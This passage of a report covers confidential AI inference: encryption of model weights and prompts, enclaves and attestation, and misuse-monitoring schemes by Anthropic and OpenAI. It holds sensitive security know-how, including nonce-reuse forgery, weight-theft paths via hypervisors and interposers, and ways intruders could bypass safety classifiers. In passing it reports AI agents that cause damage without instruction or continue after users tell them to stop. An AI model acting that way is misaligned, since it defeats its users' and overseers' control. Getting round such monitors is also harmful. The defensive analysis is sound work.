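One key can therefore encrypt the whole model about 2,250 times. Decryption doesn't count towards this limit, so neither does loading the same encrypted file onto thousands of servers. But a developer that saved a newly encrypted copy of a model every hour during training would reach the limit in about 94 days. Encrypting the model in smaller pieces uses up the limit faster, and with pieces of 4 KiB, one key could encrypt the model only eight times.

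The limit exists because random nonces can repeat. With 2³² random nonces of 96 bits each, the chance that any two are the same is about 1 in 8.6 billion. NIST allows at most 1 in 4.3 billion. The chance grows with the square of the number of encryptions, so ten times as many encryptions make a repeat about a hundred times as likely.

If GCM reuses a nonce for two pieces of the weights, it encrypts both with the same stream of bits. A thief who compares the encrypted pieces can cancel out the stream and learn how the originals differ. If the thief already knows one original, perhaps because it came from a model that anyone can download, they can use the difference to work out the other.

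This exposes at most 1 MiB of the example model, but NIST warns that an attacker can probably use a repeated nonce to work out a secret value used to compute every tag made with that key. The attacker could then change encrypted weights and calculate tags that the loader would accept. If the attacker knew the original weights, they could replace them with weights of their choice.

The system can avoid random nonce repeats by using a counter. NIST suggests using 32 bits of the nonce to identify the machine and 64 bits to count its messages, which removes the limit of 2³² encryptions. But the count must never go backwards. If an operator restored a virtual machine from an earlier saved copy, the machine could repeat all the nonces it had used since that copy was made. NIST requires designers to ensure that a power failure doesn't cause such a repeat.

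A simpler solution is to use envelope encryption, with a new data key each time the owner encrypts the model. Encrypting the model once in 1 MiB pieces uses only about 0.04% of a key's limit. The extra keys take up almost no space, and a thief who steals one can decrypt only one copy of the model.

NIST is working on a version of GCM for larger amounts of data. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reported that participants at two workshops had described the limit on random nonces as a significant problem. In its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), NIST proposes a wider variant and asks whether 2⁶⁴ encryptions per key would be enough. At that limit, one key could encrypt the example model nearly 10 trillion times in 1 MiB pieces. NIST had not yet drafted the revised standard when it published the second call in June 2026.

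## How prompts are kept from the operator

The owner of the weights can encrypt them weeks before a server loads them and decide later which enclaves may have the key. A customer can't prepare that far ahead, because the prompt doesn't exist until someone types it and the answer is due within seconds. The machine that produces the answer may also belong to the company the customer wants to keep from reading the prompt. Answers must be sent back to the customer, but Anthropic calls the weights "a simpler story" because the loader decrypts them and never releases them.

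### What a prompt touches on the way

Suppose a hospital doctor asks a model whether a new drug is safe for a patient. Before the model runs, software has to check the hospital's account, split the text into tokens and add the conversation's earlier messages. It may also search the hospital's files for the patient's test results. Everything the system fetches needs the same protection as the doctor's question.

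Retrieval-augmented generation fetches documents to add to a prompt. If the search runs outside the enclave, the operator sees the query. Encrypting the documents helps only partly, because the operator can still see which files the system fetches. If they come from the cancer ward's folder, the operator learns something about the patient.

With prompt caching, the system keeps the KV cache from one request and reuses it for later ones that begin with the same text. The cache takes up far more space than the text. Take a hypothetical model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at 2 bytes per number:

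2,048 × 2 bytes × 80 = 327,680 bytes per token

A prompt of 2,000 English words is roughly 2,700 tokens:

2,700 × 327,680 bytes ≈ 0.88 GB

A prompt that takes up about 12 kilobytes as text takes up much more space as the numbers the model caches while processing it. Those numbers are as private as the text, because someone who had them and the model could load them and ask the model to repeat the prompt. Accelerators don't have room for the caches of every idle conversation, so an operator may want to move some to ordinary memory or disk. The enclave has to encrypt those caches before they leave the accelerator, and it has to keep the key.

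A cache that several customers share can leak information about their prompts even if nobody can read it. The model answers sooner when it has already processed the start of a prompt, so a customer could guess how someone else's prompt begins, send the guess and time the reply. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this, but the model then has to process some of the same text again for each customer.

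Models also use tools, for example through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting them to outside programs and data. If the model looks up the drug on a search engine, the search company has to read the query to answer it. An enclave around the model can only restrict which outside services the model reaches. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the list of permitted services may be too broad, or may fall out of date when engineers update the enclave's program. An attacker inside the enclave could then send prompts out through a service that is still on the list but no longer needed.

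### Where the encryption ends

Online services routinely encrypt prompts sent over the internet. Privacy depends on which computer decrypts them, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two arrangements.

In the simpler design, the service provider decrypts the prompt and forwards it to the enclave. According to the paper, encrypting it again for that step would be pointless because the provider already has access to it. This design can still keep the prompt from the model owner, which may be enough for a hospital that trusts its cloud provider with patient records but doesn't trust the developer of the model the provider hosts.

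With end-to-end encryption, only the enclave can decrypt the prompt. The hospital's software can arrange this by checking the enclave itself:

1. It receives the enclave's attestation, which contains a public key.
2. It checks the hardware's signature and compares the measurement with a version it trusts.
3. It encrypts the prompt with a fresh key, encrypts that key with the enclave's public key, and sends both.
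4. The enclave recovers the key, decrypts the prompt and runs the model. It encrypts the answer before sending it back.

The operator's other servers carry these messages without being able to read them.

Alternatively, the hospital can encrypt the prompt using a key server whose policy allows only an approved enclave to decrypt it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point to a sample project for Amazon's Nitro Enclaves that works this way. The key server checks the attestation, so the hospital's software doesn't have to. The hospital can also encrypt a document today and let an enclave that starts next week read it. But anyone who can edit the policy can gain access to the prompts, so this method offers little protection if the operator controls the key server.

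| Arrangement | Who checks the enclave for the customer | Can the operator read the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption ends at the service provider | Nobody needs to, since the provider has the prompt anyway | Yes |
| End-to-end, client checks the attestation | The customer's own software | Not without breaking the enclave or the check |
| End-to-end, through a key server | The key server | Yes, if the operator controls the key server |

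Direct checking is awkward for a large service, which may not choose a server until the request arrives. The client can instead encrypt the prompt once and wrap the key separately for several enclaves, so that any of them can answer. At 100 bytes per wrapped key, ten enclaves add 1 kilobyte to the 12-kilobyte prompt. But an attacker who has recorded the message and broken into any one of those enclaves can read it.

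End-to-end encryption also leaves the size and timing of messages visible. AES-GCM, for example, produces encrypted text of the same length as the original, plus a tag, usually 16 bytes. If the enclave sent each word of its answer separately, "benign" would make a 22-byte message and "malignant" a 25-byte one, so the operator could tell the two diagnoses apart without any key. Padding every message to 32 bytes would hide this difference, and sending several words at a time would hide more.

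### Anthropic's path and the server it leaves out

Anthropic's 2025 design decrypts prompts twice, first at the API server and again at the loader. Anthropic wrote that the security of the API server was "equally important" but outside the scope of its post. In the closing summary, Anthropic promises to decrypt customer data only in places "with enhanced hardware-based security controls". Read literally, that includes the API server, but the post describes such controls only for the loader.

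Anthropic's design could belong to either of the two arrangements, depending on whether the API server runs in its own enclave. If the server is an ordinary machine, encryption ends at the service provider, and an Anthropic employee or an intruder with control of that machine could read every prompt that passed through it, however good the loader was. If the server runs in its own enclave, prompts could stay hidden from Anthropic's staff. But that enclave would contain most of the logic behind a Claude request, and Anthropic designed the loader to keep frequently changing code outside the protected boundary.

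A developer could compromise by splitting the API server. An unprotected server could handle account checks and billing, which require the sender's identity and the request's approximate length but not its text. A small protected program could then tokenize the text. Anthropic does not say whether it planned anything like this.

The post also does not say who encrypts the request. It says this happens "at a point before it arrives at Anthropic servers", which could mean on the customer's computer or on another company's server in front of Anthropic's. If another company encrypts the request, that company could also read the prompt. The published path includes no step in which the customer's software checks an attestation.

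The design is much more complete for the weights, because only the loader and the accelerators need a readable copy. The post opens with a promise to users of a "cryptographically guaranteed" form of trust, but the design it describes comes closer to providing that for Anthropic's weights than for users' prompts.

### Private clouds already in service

Apple, Meta and Google run services designed around protecting the user's data. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* defines a private AI cloud as one whose provider cannot access that data even with root privileges, which give full administrative control of a server.

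Apple's Private Cloud Compute, from 2024, is the earliest of the three. It handles the more demanding tasks from Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features. *OpenPcc* calls it the current state of the art and compares its security model to that of iOS. The inference service runs in an attestable environment.

Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing, which lets people use Meta AI on their WhatsApp messages. WhatsApp already encrypts messages between users' phones, so an ordinary AI server would have given Meta access to text it could not otherwise read. Meta promises that "not even Meta or WhatsApp" can read what the service processes. Its attested connections were among those in which Sardar's team found the relay weakness, so even a sound enclave does not protect messages if the phone can be tricked into connecting to a different machine.

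Google's Private AI Compute, also from 2025, is the hardest of the three for outsiders to examine. *OpenPcc* reports that Google keeps the source code closed and provides no binary to inspect. This limits what outsiders can learn from the public logs of enclave code that all three companies use.

A public log is a list that the operator can add to but not quietly edit. Before the operator puts a new version of the enclave into service, it adds that version's measurement to the log, and the user's device can refuse to send a prompt to any enclave whose measurement is missing. The device doesn't have to download the whole list. A common method arranges the entries in a tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing those results in pairs, until one hash stands for the entire log. Since 2²⁰ is a little over a million, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million:

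20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

With a public log, an operator would have to leave a permanent record of every enclave version it used, even if it used a prompt-copying version on only one person for an afternoon. The operator might try to show that person a different log from everyone else's, so devices and independent observers also need a way to compare the final hash of the log each one sees.

The log is most useful when researchers can download the program behind an entry and inspect it for code that stores prompts. If they have only the measurement, they can tell that Google has changed something, but not what.

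The protection also depends on the user's software. Meta makes WhatsApp and Apple makes iOS, so each company supplies the software that checks its own promise not to read prompts. An update could weaken the check on the phone without changing the enclave or its log.

None of this necessarily protects the weights. The essay's definition of a private cloud covers only user data, and a company running its own model in its own data centre has little reason to hide the weights from itself. Even if the model runs in an enclave, an employee can copy the weights from an ordinary storage server if they have access to it and it supplies the weights unencrypted. To protect the weights from the operator too, the service would need to encrypt them and control the release of the keys, as in the reference design.

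### Hiding who is asking

An operator who cannot read prompts may still know who sent them, which can make it easier to get at their contents. Suppose a hacker has secretly compromised one server out of 1,000. If the system distributes requests at random, that server receives about 0.1% of each person's prompts. But a hacker who can recognise a particular journalist's requests and control where they go could send all of them to that server.

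A relay run by another company can hide the user's network address from the operator. The phone encrypts its request and sends it to the relay, which sees the address but cannot read the request. The relay then forwards the request to the operator without the address. This protection fails if the two companies compare their records.

The operator also needs to know that the sender is a genuine user, but an ordinary login would reveal the name that the relay hides. Blind signatures solve this by letting the service sign a token without seeing it. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, but the method also works with small ones. In this example, all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 33, the public exponent is 3, and the service's secret exponent is 7.

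1. The phone picks the token 5 and disguises it with a random number, 2. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 while logged in.
2. The service checks the account and signs the 7 by calculating 7⁷, which leaves 28.
3. The phone removes the disguise by multiplying by 17, because 2 × 17 = 34 leaves 1. The result is 28 × 17 = 476, which leaves 14.
4. Later, the phone sends the token 5 and the signature 14 through the relay, without logging in. The service calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

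The service saw 7 and 28 with the user's name, and 5 and 14 with the prompt. With large numbers and a properly random disguise, it cannot connect the two pairs. It can still stop people from using a token twice by keeping a list of accepted tokens.

This suits a service with millions of individual users better than one that sells to businesses. A company that bills a hospital by the token has to know which hospital sent the request, though it could still avoid learning which doctor sent it.

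### OpenAI's Private Inference

Businesses are the first customers for Private Inference, OpenAI's version of confidential inference. When OpenAI showed it at DevDay, the company expected to have a preview ready in the autumn, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*. The November pilot met that schedule. Private Inference is part of a package called Private Intelligence, which also includes Private Safety Processing, an automated check for misuse.

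OpenAI already offered some API customers an option called Zero Data Retention. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) explains that, under this option, OpenAI does not keep prompts and answers after processing a request, though it may keep images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that it can manually review and report them. Zero Data Retention limits what a later break-in or court order could recover, but by itself it doesn't stop someone who controls the server from reading a prompt while the model processes it.

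Private Inference is meant to cover that remaining period. Faisal reports that customers' prompts and answers stay encrypted during processing, inside what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments", and that others can independently verify the security of these environments. In ordinary inference, the processor and accelerator have to work on unencrypted numbers, so "encrypted during processing" probably means that the hardware prevents anyone outside the protected environment from reading them.

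OpenAI's page for business customers describes Private Intelligence in only one line, as "Advanced intelligence with privacy and control for sensitive business work."

OpenAI had disclosed neither the technical implementation nor the price by 26 November, according to IT之家. The public descriptions do not specify where the encryption ends, which is the difference between the two arrangements in the reference design. They include a promise of independent verification but no details of who would do it. A customer's own software might check each attestation, or an auditor might inspect the system once a year, which would give the customer much less to rely on. It is also unclear whether customers will be able to examine the code, and what happens to a prompt when the model searches the web or uses another tool.

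The project's leader, identified only as Shekar, said that OpenAI was acquiring confidential computing capacity to expand the service. That suggests the test runs on a limited set of machines, but he did not name the hardware. iXBT compares the approach to Apple's handling of Siri requests in the cloud. The comparison fits OpenAI's stated aim, but too little is public to show that the two companies use the same methods.

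In 2024, OpenAI wrote that it wanted trusted hardware to protect both model weights and user data. The 2026 accounts of Private Inference describe protection only for prompts and answers. OpenAI may also be encrypting the weights until they reach the protected environment, but it has not said so. That encryption would matter especially if OpenAI rents the machines from a cloud company.

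## Detecting misuse when the developer cannot read prompts

Developers read some prompts to catch misuse. If a user asks a model for help breaking into a company's network, an automated filter may flag the conversation, and an employee may read it before deciding whether to close the account. The employee cannot do this if the service hides prompts from the developer.

A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories such as "harmless" or "cyberattack") can still filter text automatically inside the protected environment. But a classifier that judges each request separately misses some attacks. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. An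 engineer doing ordinary work might ask either question.

A rough calculation shows how much the combination matters. Suppose there is one attacker for every 100,000 ordinary users, and an attacker is five times as likely as anyone else to ask a certain kind of question. After one such question, the odds that the user is an attacker are still only 5 to 100,000. If the user asks seven, and each counts as independent evidence, the odds become:

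5⁷ ÷ 100,000 = 78,125 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.78

That is a probability of about 44%, high enough to justify a closer look. A classifier that retains nothing after judging each request can only assess requests one at a time. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can detect behaviour over time only if it retains some information over time. Somebody therefore has to store the conversations, or at least a record derived from them.

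### A signature from a safety classifier

Anthropic's 2025 post on the trusted loader contains a proposal for checking single requests. Among the safeguards that more capable models might make necessary at the loader, Anthropic lists "requiring a signature from a safety classifier in order to run inference". The proposal is no longer than that. It does not specify what the classifier would sign or how the loader would check it, but a version that fits the rest of the design might work like this:

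1. The API server turns the prompt into tokens and sends an encrypted copy to the classifier.
2. The classifier decrypts the tokens and judges them. If it approves, it signs a short statement containing a hash of the tokens, the name of the model and a number that it will never use again.
3. The untrusted inference server passes the encrypted tokens and the signed statement to the loader.
4. The loader decrypts the tokens, calculates their hash and compares it with the one in the statement. It also checks the signature and makes sure that it has not seen the number before. If any check fails, it refuses to run the model.

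Without the hash, the inference server could attach the approval for a question about cooking to a question about making a poison. The number prevents the server from reusing an approval. Otherwise, an intruder could run a borderline prompt 1,000 times and keep the most harmful answer, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

The statement has to cover everything the model will read, because a message such as "Now explain the second step" is harmless by itself but may not be after the earlier messages in a conversation. If the system reuses a KV cache, the loader also has to check that the cached values came from text the classifier approved. The classifier should encrypt the statement too, since the inference server could otherwise hash likely prompts until it found a match.

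The inference server can reach the accelerator only through the loader, so it could not bypass a check placed there. An intruder who took over the server could delete a check in the server's own code, but could not make the loader skip one. The original design lets such an intruder send the model any prompt. A check in the loader would partly fix this weakness by letting the intruder run only prompts that the classifier approves.

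The classifier's signing key would need protection, since anyone who stole it could approve any prompt. The classifier could run in its own enclave and receive the signing key from the key server after attestation. The loader would need only the matching public key, so engineers could retrain the classifier every week without changing the loader.

A signature issued before the model runs cannot cover the answer. The loader could hold back the output until the classifier had approved that too, perhaps 50 tokens at a time. A 500-token answer would then need ten checks, each adding a short delay. Houze's attacker would probably still get through, because each request looks harmless.

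### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic responded to this problem in June 2026 by announcing that it would retain customers' prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models, which include Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule replaced zero data retention on those models.

Anthropic expected the retention rule to be unpopular. In a risk report quoted by Axios, it acknowledged that the rule posed a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not do the same. But it called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

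Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) gives stolen logins as one reason Anthropic wanted to store data. Anthropic had seen attackers use them, and a thief's requests can look ordinary one at a time, so a monitor can spot the thief only by comparing several days of activity with the account's normal use. Anthropic also wanted to catch AI agents that start doing damage without instruction from their users. It argued that catching these problems required storing data for a meaningful period, but Help Net Security points out that Anthropic did not argue for 30 days in particular.

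Many regulated companies accepted the reasoning but still could not use the models, because they would have had to tell their customers that Anthropic now held the data, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storing sensitive material.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previews a different arrangement called Private Safety Processing, an automated review of related requests that keeps their content from OpenAI's staff. The post mentions attacks spread over several conversations, people who repeatedly probe a model's safeguards, groups that coordinate across accounts, and agents that carry on after a user tells them to stop.

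Under OpenAI's zero data retention, prompts and answers stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys the customer controls. In both cases, automated systems look for patterns of misuse across the stored conversations. When they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

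OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records and may choose to share some of them with OpenAI, for instance to appeal. The system is for eligible business and API customers, and Axios notes that it does not cover the consumer versions of ChatGPT.

According to the post, OpenAI's staff cannot read content stored on its infrastructure because they have no copy of the keys. Withholding the keys is not enough protection on its own, because the conversations must be decrypted for the review software to read them. If they were decrypted on an ordinary OpenAI server, an administrator with full control of the machine could copy the text during the review without holding the customer's key.

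An enclave could close this gap if the customer's key server released the key only to an approved version of the review software. But the August post mentions neither a TEE nor attestation, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details were not yet public. OpenAI promised to publish them in a white paper in September.

The rollout began that month, according to iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*. That article and Faisal, both from late November, connect confidential computing with Private Inference and describe Private Safety Processing only as an automated check that does not store customer data at OpenAI. It is therefore unclear whether the safety review uses enclaves. If a customer used both products, the review would need to run inside a protected environment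 or on the customer's machines to keep the inference private.

Tetali, of OpenAI, argues in the abstract of his talk on safety and privacy that confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access to users' data. He calls this an open area of exploration and does not mention Private Safety Processing.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

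Less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system that also leaves the records with the customer. It said that more than 100 customers had helped design EFS, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Many of these customers already had staff with clearance to read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. Anthropic explains in TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* that customers wanted the reviewer to be "one of their own". Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention.

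EFS opened as a public beta on 23 November. The 30-day requirement remains, Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, but the customer now keeps the records in its own cloud storage and holds the encryption keys. Software from Anthropic scans the records in occasional 15-minute sessions. If it finds signs of an attack, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that this lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged conversations. The customer's security team reads those conversations and reports back.

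In the September description, the alert went to the customer. By November, the plan was for Anthropic to receive an alert too, but without access to the conversations.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that only automated systems, not staff at Anthropic or the cloud provider, can read the content. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data never leaves the provider's environment. The article describes customer-held keys, access policies and audit logs but no enclave. As with OpenAI's system, the customer needs to know who controls the machine that decrypts the records.

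| | Anthropic's June 2026 rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | With Anthropic, for 30 days | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | In the customer's cloud storage, for 30 days |
| What the developer receives | The conversations | Category and severity of an alert | An alert and monitoring metadata |
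| Who investigates an alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer |
| Status in late November 2026 | Still applies to non-enterprise users | Rollout began in September | Public beta |

The first column still matters because the new system does not cover non-enterprise users of Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed*.

### Alerts the developer cannot check

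Attacks are rare, so even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose business customers have 10 million conversations a day, of which 10 belong to real attacks. A monitor that catches 9 of those and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others would produce:

9 real alerts + about 1,000 false alerts

Fewer than 1% of the alerts would be real. A reviewer who can read the conversations could quickly dismiss many of the false ones, such as those triggered by a bank's security team testing its own network. A developer that sees only "cyberattack, high severity" cannot tell that test from a real attack.

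The customer has to do this work instead. Gogia argues in CBINEWS that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it. A large bank can employ people to review alerts every day, but a small company may not be able to. A company also has little reason to report itself if its own managers ordered the attack, though it has every reason to investigate a stolen login. The developer would then have to decide whether to suspend a paying customer based only on a category and a severity.

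The developer also loses the conversations that would best help it improve the monitor. Under EFS, Anthropic does not train its classifiers on the stored conversations. If the monitor keeps mistaking one kind of accounting work for fraud, Anthropic may see many alerts in one category without learning why. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details of how it would handle false positives. Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza EFS* said that nobody could judge the accuracy of EFS before it ran at a larger scale.

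Tetali lists appeals among the difficulties of these architectures. To prove its innocence, a customer may have to give the developer the conversation it was trying to protect. Redacting its clients' names may also remove the evidence. The developer has to know that the transcript is genuine, because the customer controls the storage and could have edited it. The developer could detect any change by keeping a 32-byte keyed hash of each conversation. OpenAI's post does not mention such a check or explain what happens if a customer deletes records before the review.

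He also lists incidents as a difficulty. According to Help Net Security's summary, Anthropic's September threat report documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent assigned tasks to others and kept stolen logins between sessions. If attackers split such an operation evenly across ten companies' accounts, each company's storage would hold only a tenth of the evidence. Monitoring each store separately could miss the pattern, and combining them would require some information to leave the customers' control. Attackers can also spread their work over time. If records are kept for 30 days, a scan on 5 November cannot read a question asked on 1 October, so it can connect that question to a later one only if the monitor kept a note of it.

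Customers, meanwhile, have to trust a classifier that reads everything they send. A small signal limits how much it could leak. With, say, 20 categories and 5 levels of severity, one alert can convey at most:

log₂(20 × 5) ≈ 6.6 bits

Sending out a 12-kilobyte prompt this way would take about 14,500 alerts. But a single alert is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bank's lawyers are discussing a particular merger. A dishonest developer could train the classifier to raise a low-severity alert whenever the lawyers discussed it. The customer might notice an odd alert in its own records, provided it receives every alert the developer does.

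Inspecting the classifier would give customers better assurance, but an attacker with a copy could test prompts against it until one got through. An independent auditor could examine it in private, and attestation could then prove that the approved version is the one in use. Software updates, also on Tetali's list, make this hard to sustain because developers have to change their classifiers as attackers find new tricks. If the auditor needs two weeks to approve a version, the developer must either leave a known weakness open until then or ask customers to trust a classifier that nobody outside the company has checked.

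## What each design still has to trust

In computer security, trusting a part of a system means depending on it to protect a secret, which may get out if that part fails. The parts a design trusts, including people, form its trusted computing base. A smaller base gives an attacker fewer targets.

In the table below, "untrusted" means the secrets should stay safe even if an attacker controls that part. "Unspecified" means the developer has not published enough to tell. The entries for OpenAI record what it hoped future hardware would achieve. The last column describes the services of Apple, Google and Meta as a group. OpenAI's Private Inference has the same aim but is left out because OpenAI has disclosed so little about it that almost every row would read "unspecified".

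| Part | OpenAI, 2024 aims | Anthropic, 2025 system | Pattern Labs and Anthropic, reference design | Prompt-privacy services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host software | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Hypervisor | Untrusted | Trusted for now | Untrusted, with exceptions | Unspecified |
| Data-centre staff | Untrusted | Trusted for now | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Chip maker | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
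| Links between accelerators | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Key server | Unspecified | Trusted | Trusted | Unspecified |
| Build system | Unspecified | Trusted | Untrusted, if others can check the build | Trusted in part |
| API server | Untrusted | Trusted with prompts | Untrusted, with end-to-end encryption | Untrusted |

All the designs treat the host software as hostile and trust the chip maker, whose keys underlie every attestation. None specifies how to protect the links between accelerators, so that protection depends on the operator's generation of hardware.

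The designs differ most in how far they trust the company that runs the machines. OpenAI did not mention the hypervisor, but it wanted the weights to stay protected even if the host was compromised, and it asked for strong controls against risks from the infrastructure provider. It wrote that the weights must be out of reach of unauthorized cloud engineers and data centre technicians, and of anyone who steals their credentials or recruits them. OpenAI did not say how a developer would achieve this.

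The reference design generally treats the hypervisor as hostile, but a model owner who uses Amazon's Nitro machines has to trust the hypervisor, because the enclave requests its attestation from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore list hypervisor flaws among the dangers, including flaws that would let an attacker forge attestations. An owner who uses an Intel or AMD confidential virtual machine does not have to trust the hypervisor beneath it.

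Both 2025 designs depend on a trusted key server, although only the reference design specifies where it might run. The prompt-privacy services may not need a key server for prompts, because a phone can check an enclave and then encrypt a request directly to it. Anthropic trusts its own build system, while the reference design lets each party check the build. Apple and Meta did not have fully reproducible builds at the end of 2025, so their users still depended partly on the companies' build systems.

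Anthropic's API server decrypts prompts but never holds weights, so a break-in there would expose customers without exposing the model.

### Anthropic's reliance on its compute providers

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker fully controls every machine and network outside the TEE. Anthropic's own system, described the same month, could not withstand that attacker.

Anthropic said that widely supported technology could disable debugging and prove which code was running. The company still lacked encrypted memory that the loader could share with an accelerator, so for now it would rely on its compute providers to secure the data centres and the hypervisor software.

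NVIDIA's bounce buffer solves this problem for the H100, but a developer that runs its models on several makes of chip would need a similar route for each.

Without encrypted memory, the weights are readable in the loader's part of the server's ordinary memory while the model loads. A hypervisor can normally read the memory of the virtual machines it manages. An attacker who took over the hypervisor after start-up could copy the weights block by block as the loader decrypted them. The loader could not detect this, and its code and measurement would still be correct. Anthropic's confidentiality claim therefore does not extend to the provider's hypervisor.

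Anthropic said that attaching a root of trust to the accelerator would shrink the trust boundary. A root of trust is a component, such as a protected signing key, that every later check depends on. An accelerator with its own root of trust could decrypt the weights itself, so a malicious hypervisor would have nothing useful to copy. The design would still have to trust the accelerator's maker, the key server, and the people who approve the programs the accelerator runs.

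### The dispute over insiders

By October 2025 and into November, people on the forum LessWrong were debating whether Anthropic could safely depend on its providers. Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that Anthropic was probably violating its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits it to particular safeguards for particular levels of risk.

The policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude and have reasons to want a competitor's model. Claude was available in many of their ordinary cloud regions, which suggested to Habryka that the weights were in many ordinary data centres. An executive at one of these companies could give a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights. As evidence, he cited the fact that most of the Pattern Labs report's recommendations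 were not standard practice in data centres.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied the same protections in cloud environments as everywhere else, without exception. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that a May 2025 policy change, which excluded "sophisticated insiders", already dealt with the concern. Another Anthropic respondent, whom Habryka calls Holden, also considered the scenario out of scope. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft. With the models of that time, he worried mainly about individuals and small terrorist groups.

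Much of the disagreement was about who counts as an insider. The policy defined sophisticated insiders as people who had access to systems that process weights, or who could request temporary access. Habryka had taken this to mean perhaps 50 to 100 people at Anthropic. He estimated that including the providers' employees would raise the number to between 2,000 and 3,000. Holden answered that he did not think thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights. He said he had been thinking of authorized access all along, did not know why the policy used the broader wording, and would push for a clearer version.

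The practical question was whether someone could get the weights without authorization. One commenter cited the limits on staff access in Amazon's Nitro system and an NCC Group review that found no gaps in them. The commenter argued that standing next to a server is different from having access to its data. Habryka replied that there was a long history of attacks by people with unlimited access to hardware. Holden guessed that such a theft would be quite difficult but said he was not confident.

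Neither side thought an attempt was likely. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider it worth the risk within a year. He objected mainly that Anthropic's written policy promised more than it delivered, and did not call the company's choice reckless. He was right that Anthropic depended on its providers, because Anthropic had already written that they were responsible for physical security. It is harder to judge from outside whether a team inside a provider would succeed. NCC Group's review is good evidence about the administrative access it covered, but an engineer could attach equipment to the memory without logging in.

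### Systemic and introduced risks

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks by source. A systemic risk is a flaw in a component that the system's builders get from someone else, such as the processor, hypervisor or accelerator. An introduced risk comes from how the builders design, build or configure the system, and would exist even if all those components worked perfectly.

A cold boot attack is a systemic risk. Memory chips keep their contents for a short time after losing power, and longer if they are very cold, so an attacker with physical access may be able to read those contents. The developer can't redesign the chips. An unneeded network port left open on an enclave is an introduced risk. The developer can close the port in minutes if someone notices it.

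For systemic risks, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to watch for newly disclosed flaws and install patches promptly. RAND recommends that owners of models at its highest security level also employ experts to look for unknown flaws in these components. An attacker could plant flaws by altering a supplier's source code or tampering with a server on its way to the data centre. For introduced risks, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to have outsiders review the system and try to break into it, and to add enough layers of defence that one mistake doesn't expose everything.

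Pattern Labs and Anthropic count a bug in downloaded software, such as PyTorch or the Linux kernel, as an introduced risk when the software runs inside the enclave. They do so even though someone else made the mistake, because the developer chose to put the software there.

They also say that some systemic risks may be outside the threat model, but don't list them. Under the definition they quote from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, reading the protected data should be "not an economically or logically viable attack", so how well an enclave meets the definition depends on what an attack costs.

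### Physical attacks on processor enclaves

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the memory of protected servers. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and can observe or alter the signals between them.

To save time, the processors encrypt this memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. If a program writes 0 to an address, then 1, then 0 again, an observer sees the first encrypted value return. The observer can't decrypt the values but can tell when the data repeats, and over a long calculation these repetitions can reveal a secret key.

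| Attack | Researchers | Protection attacked | What they obtained | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
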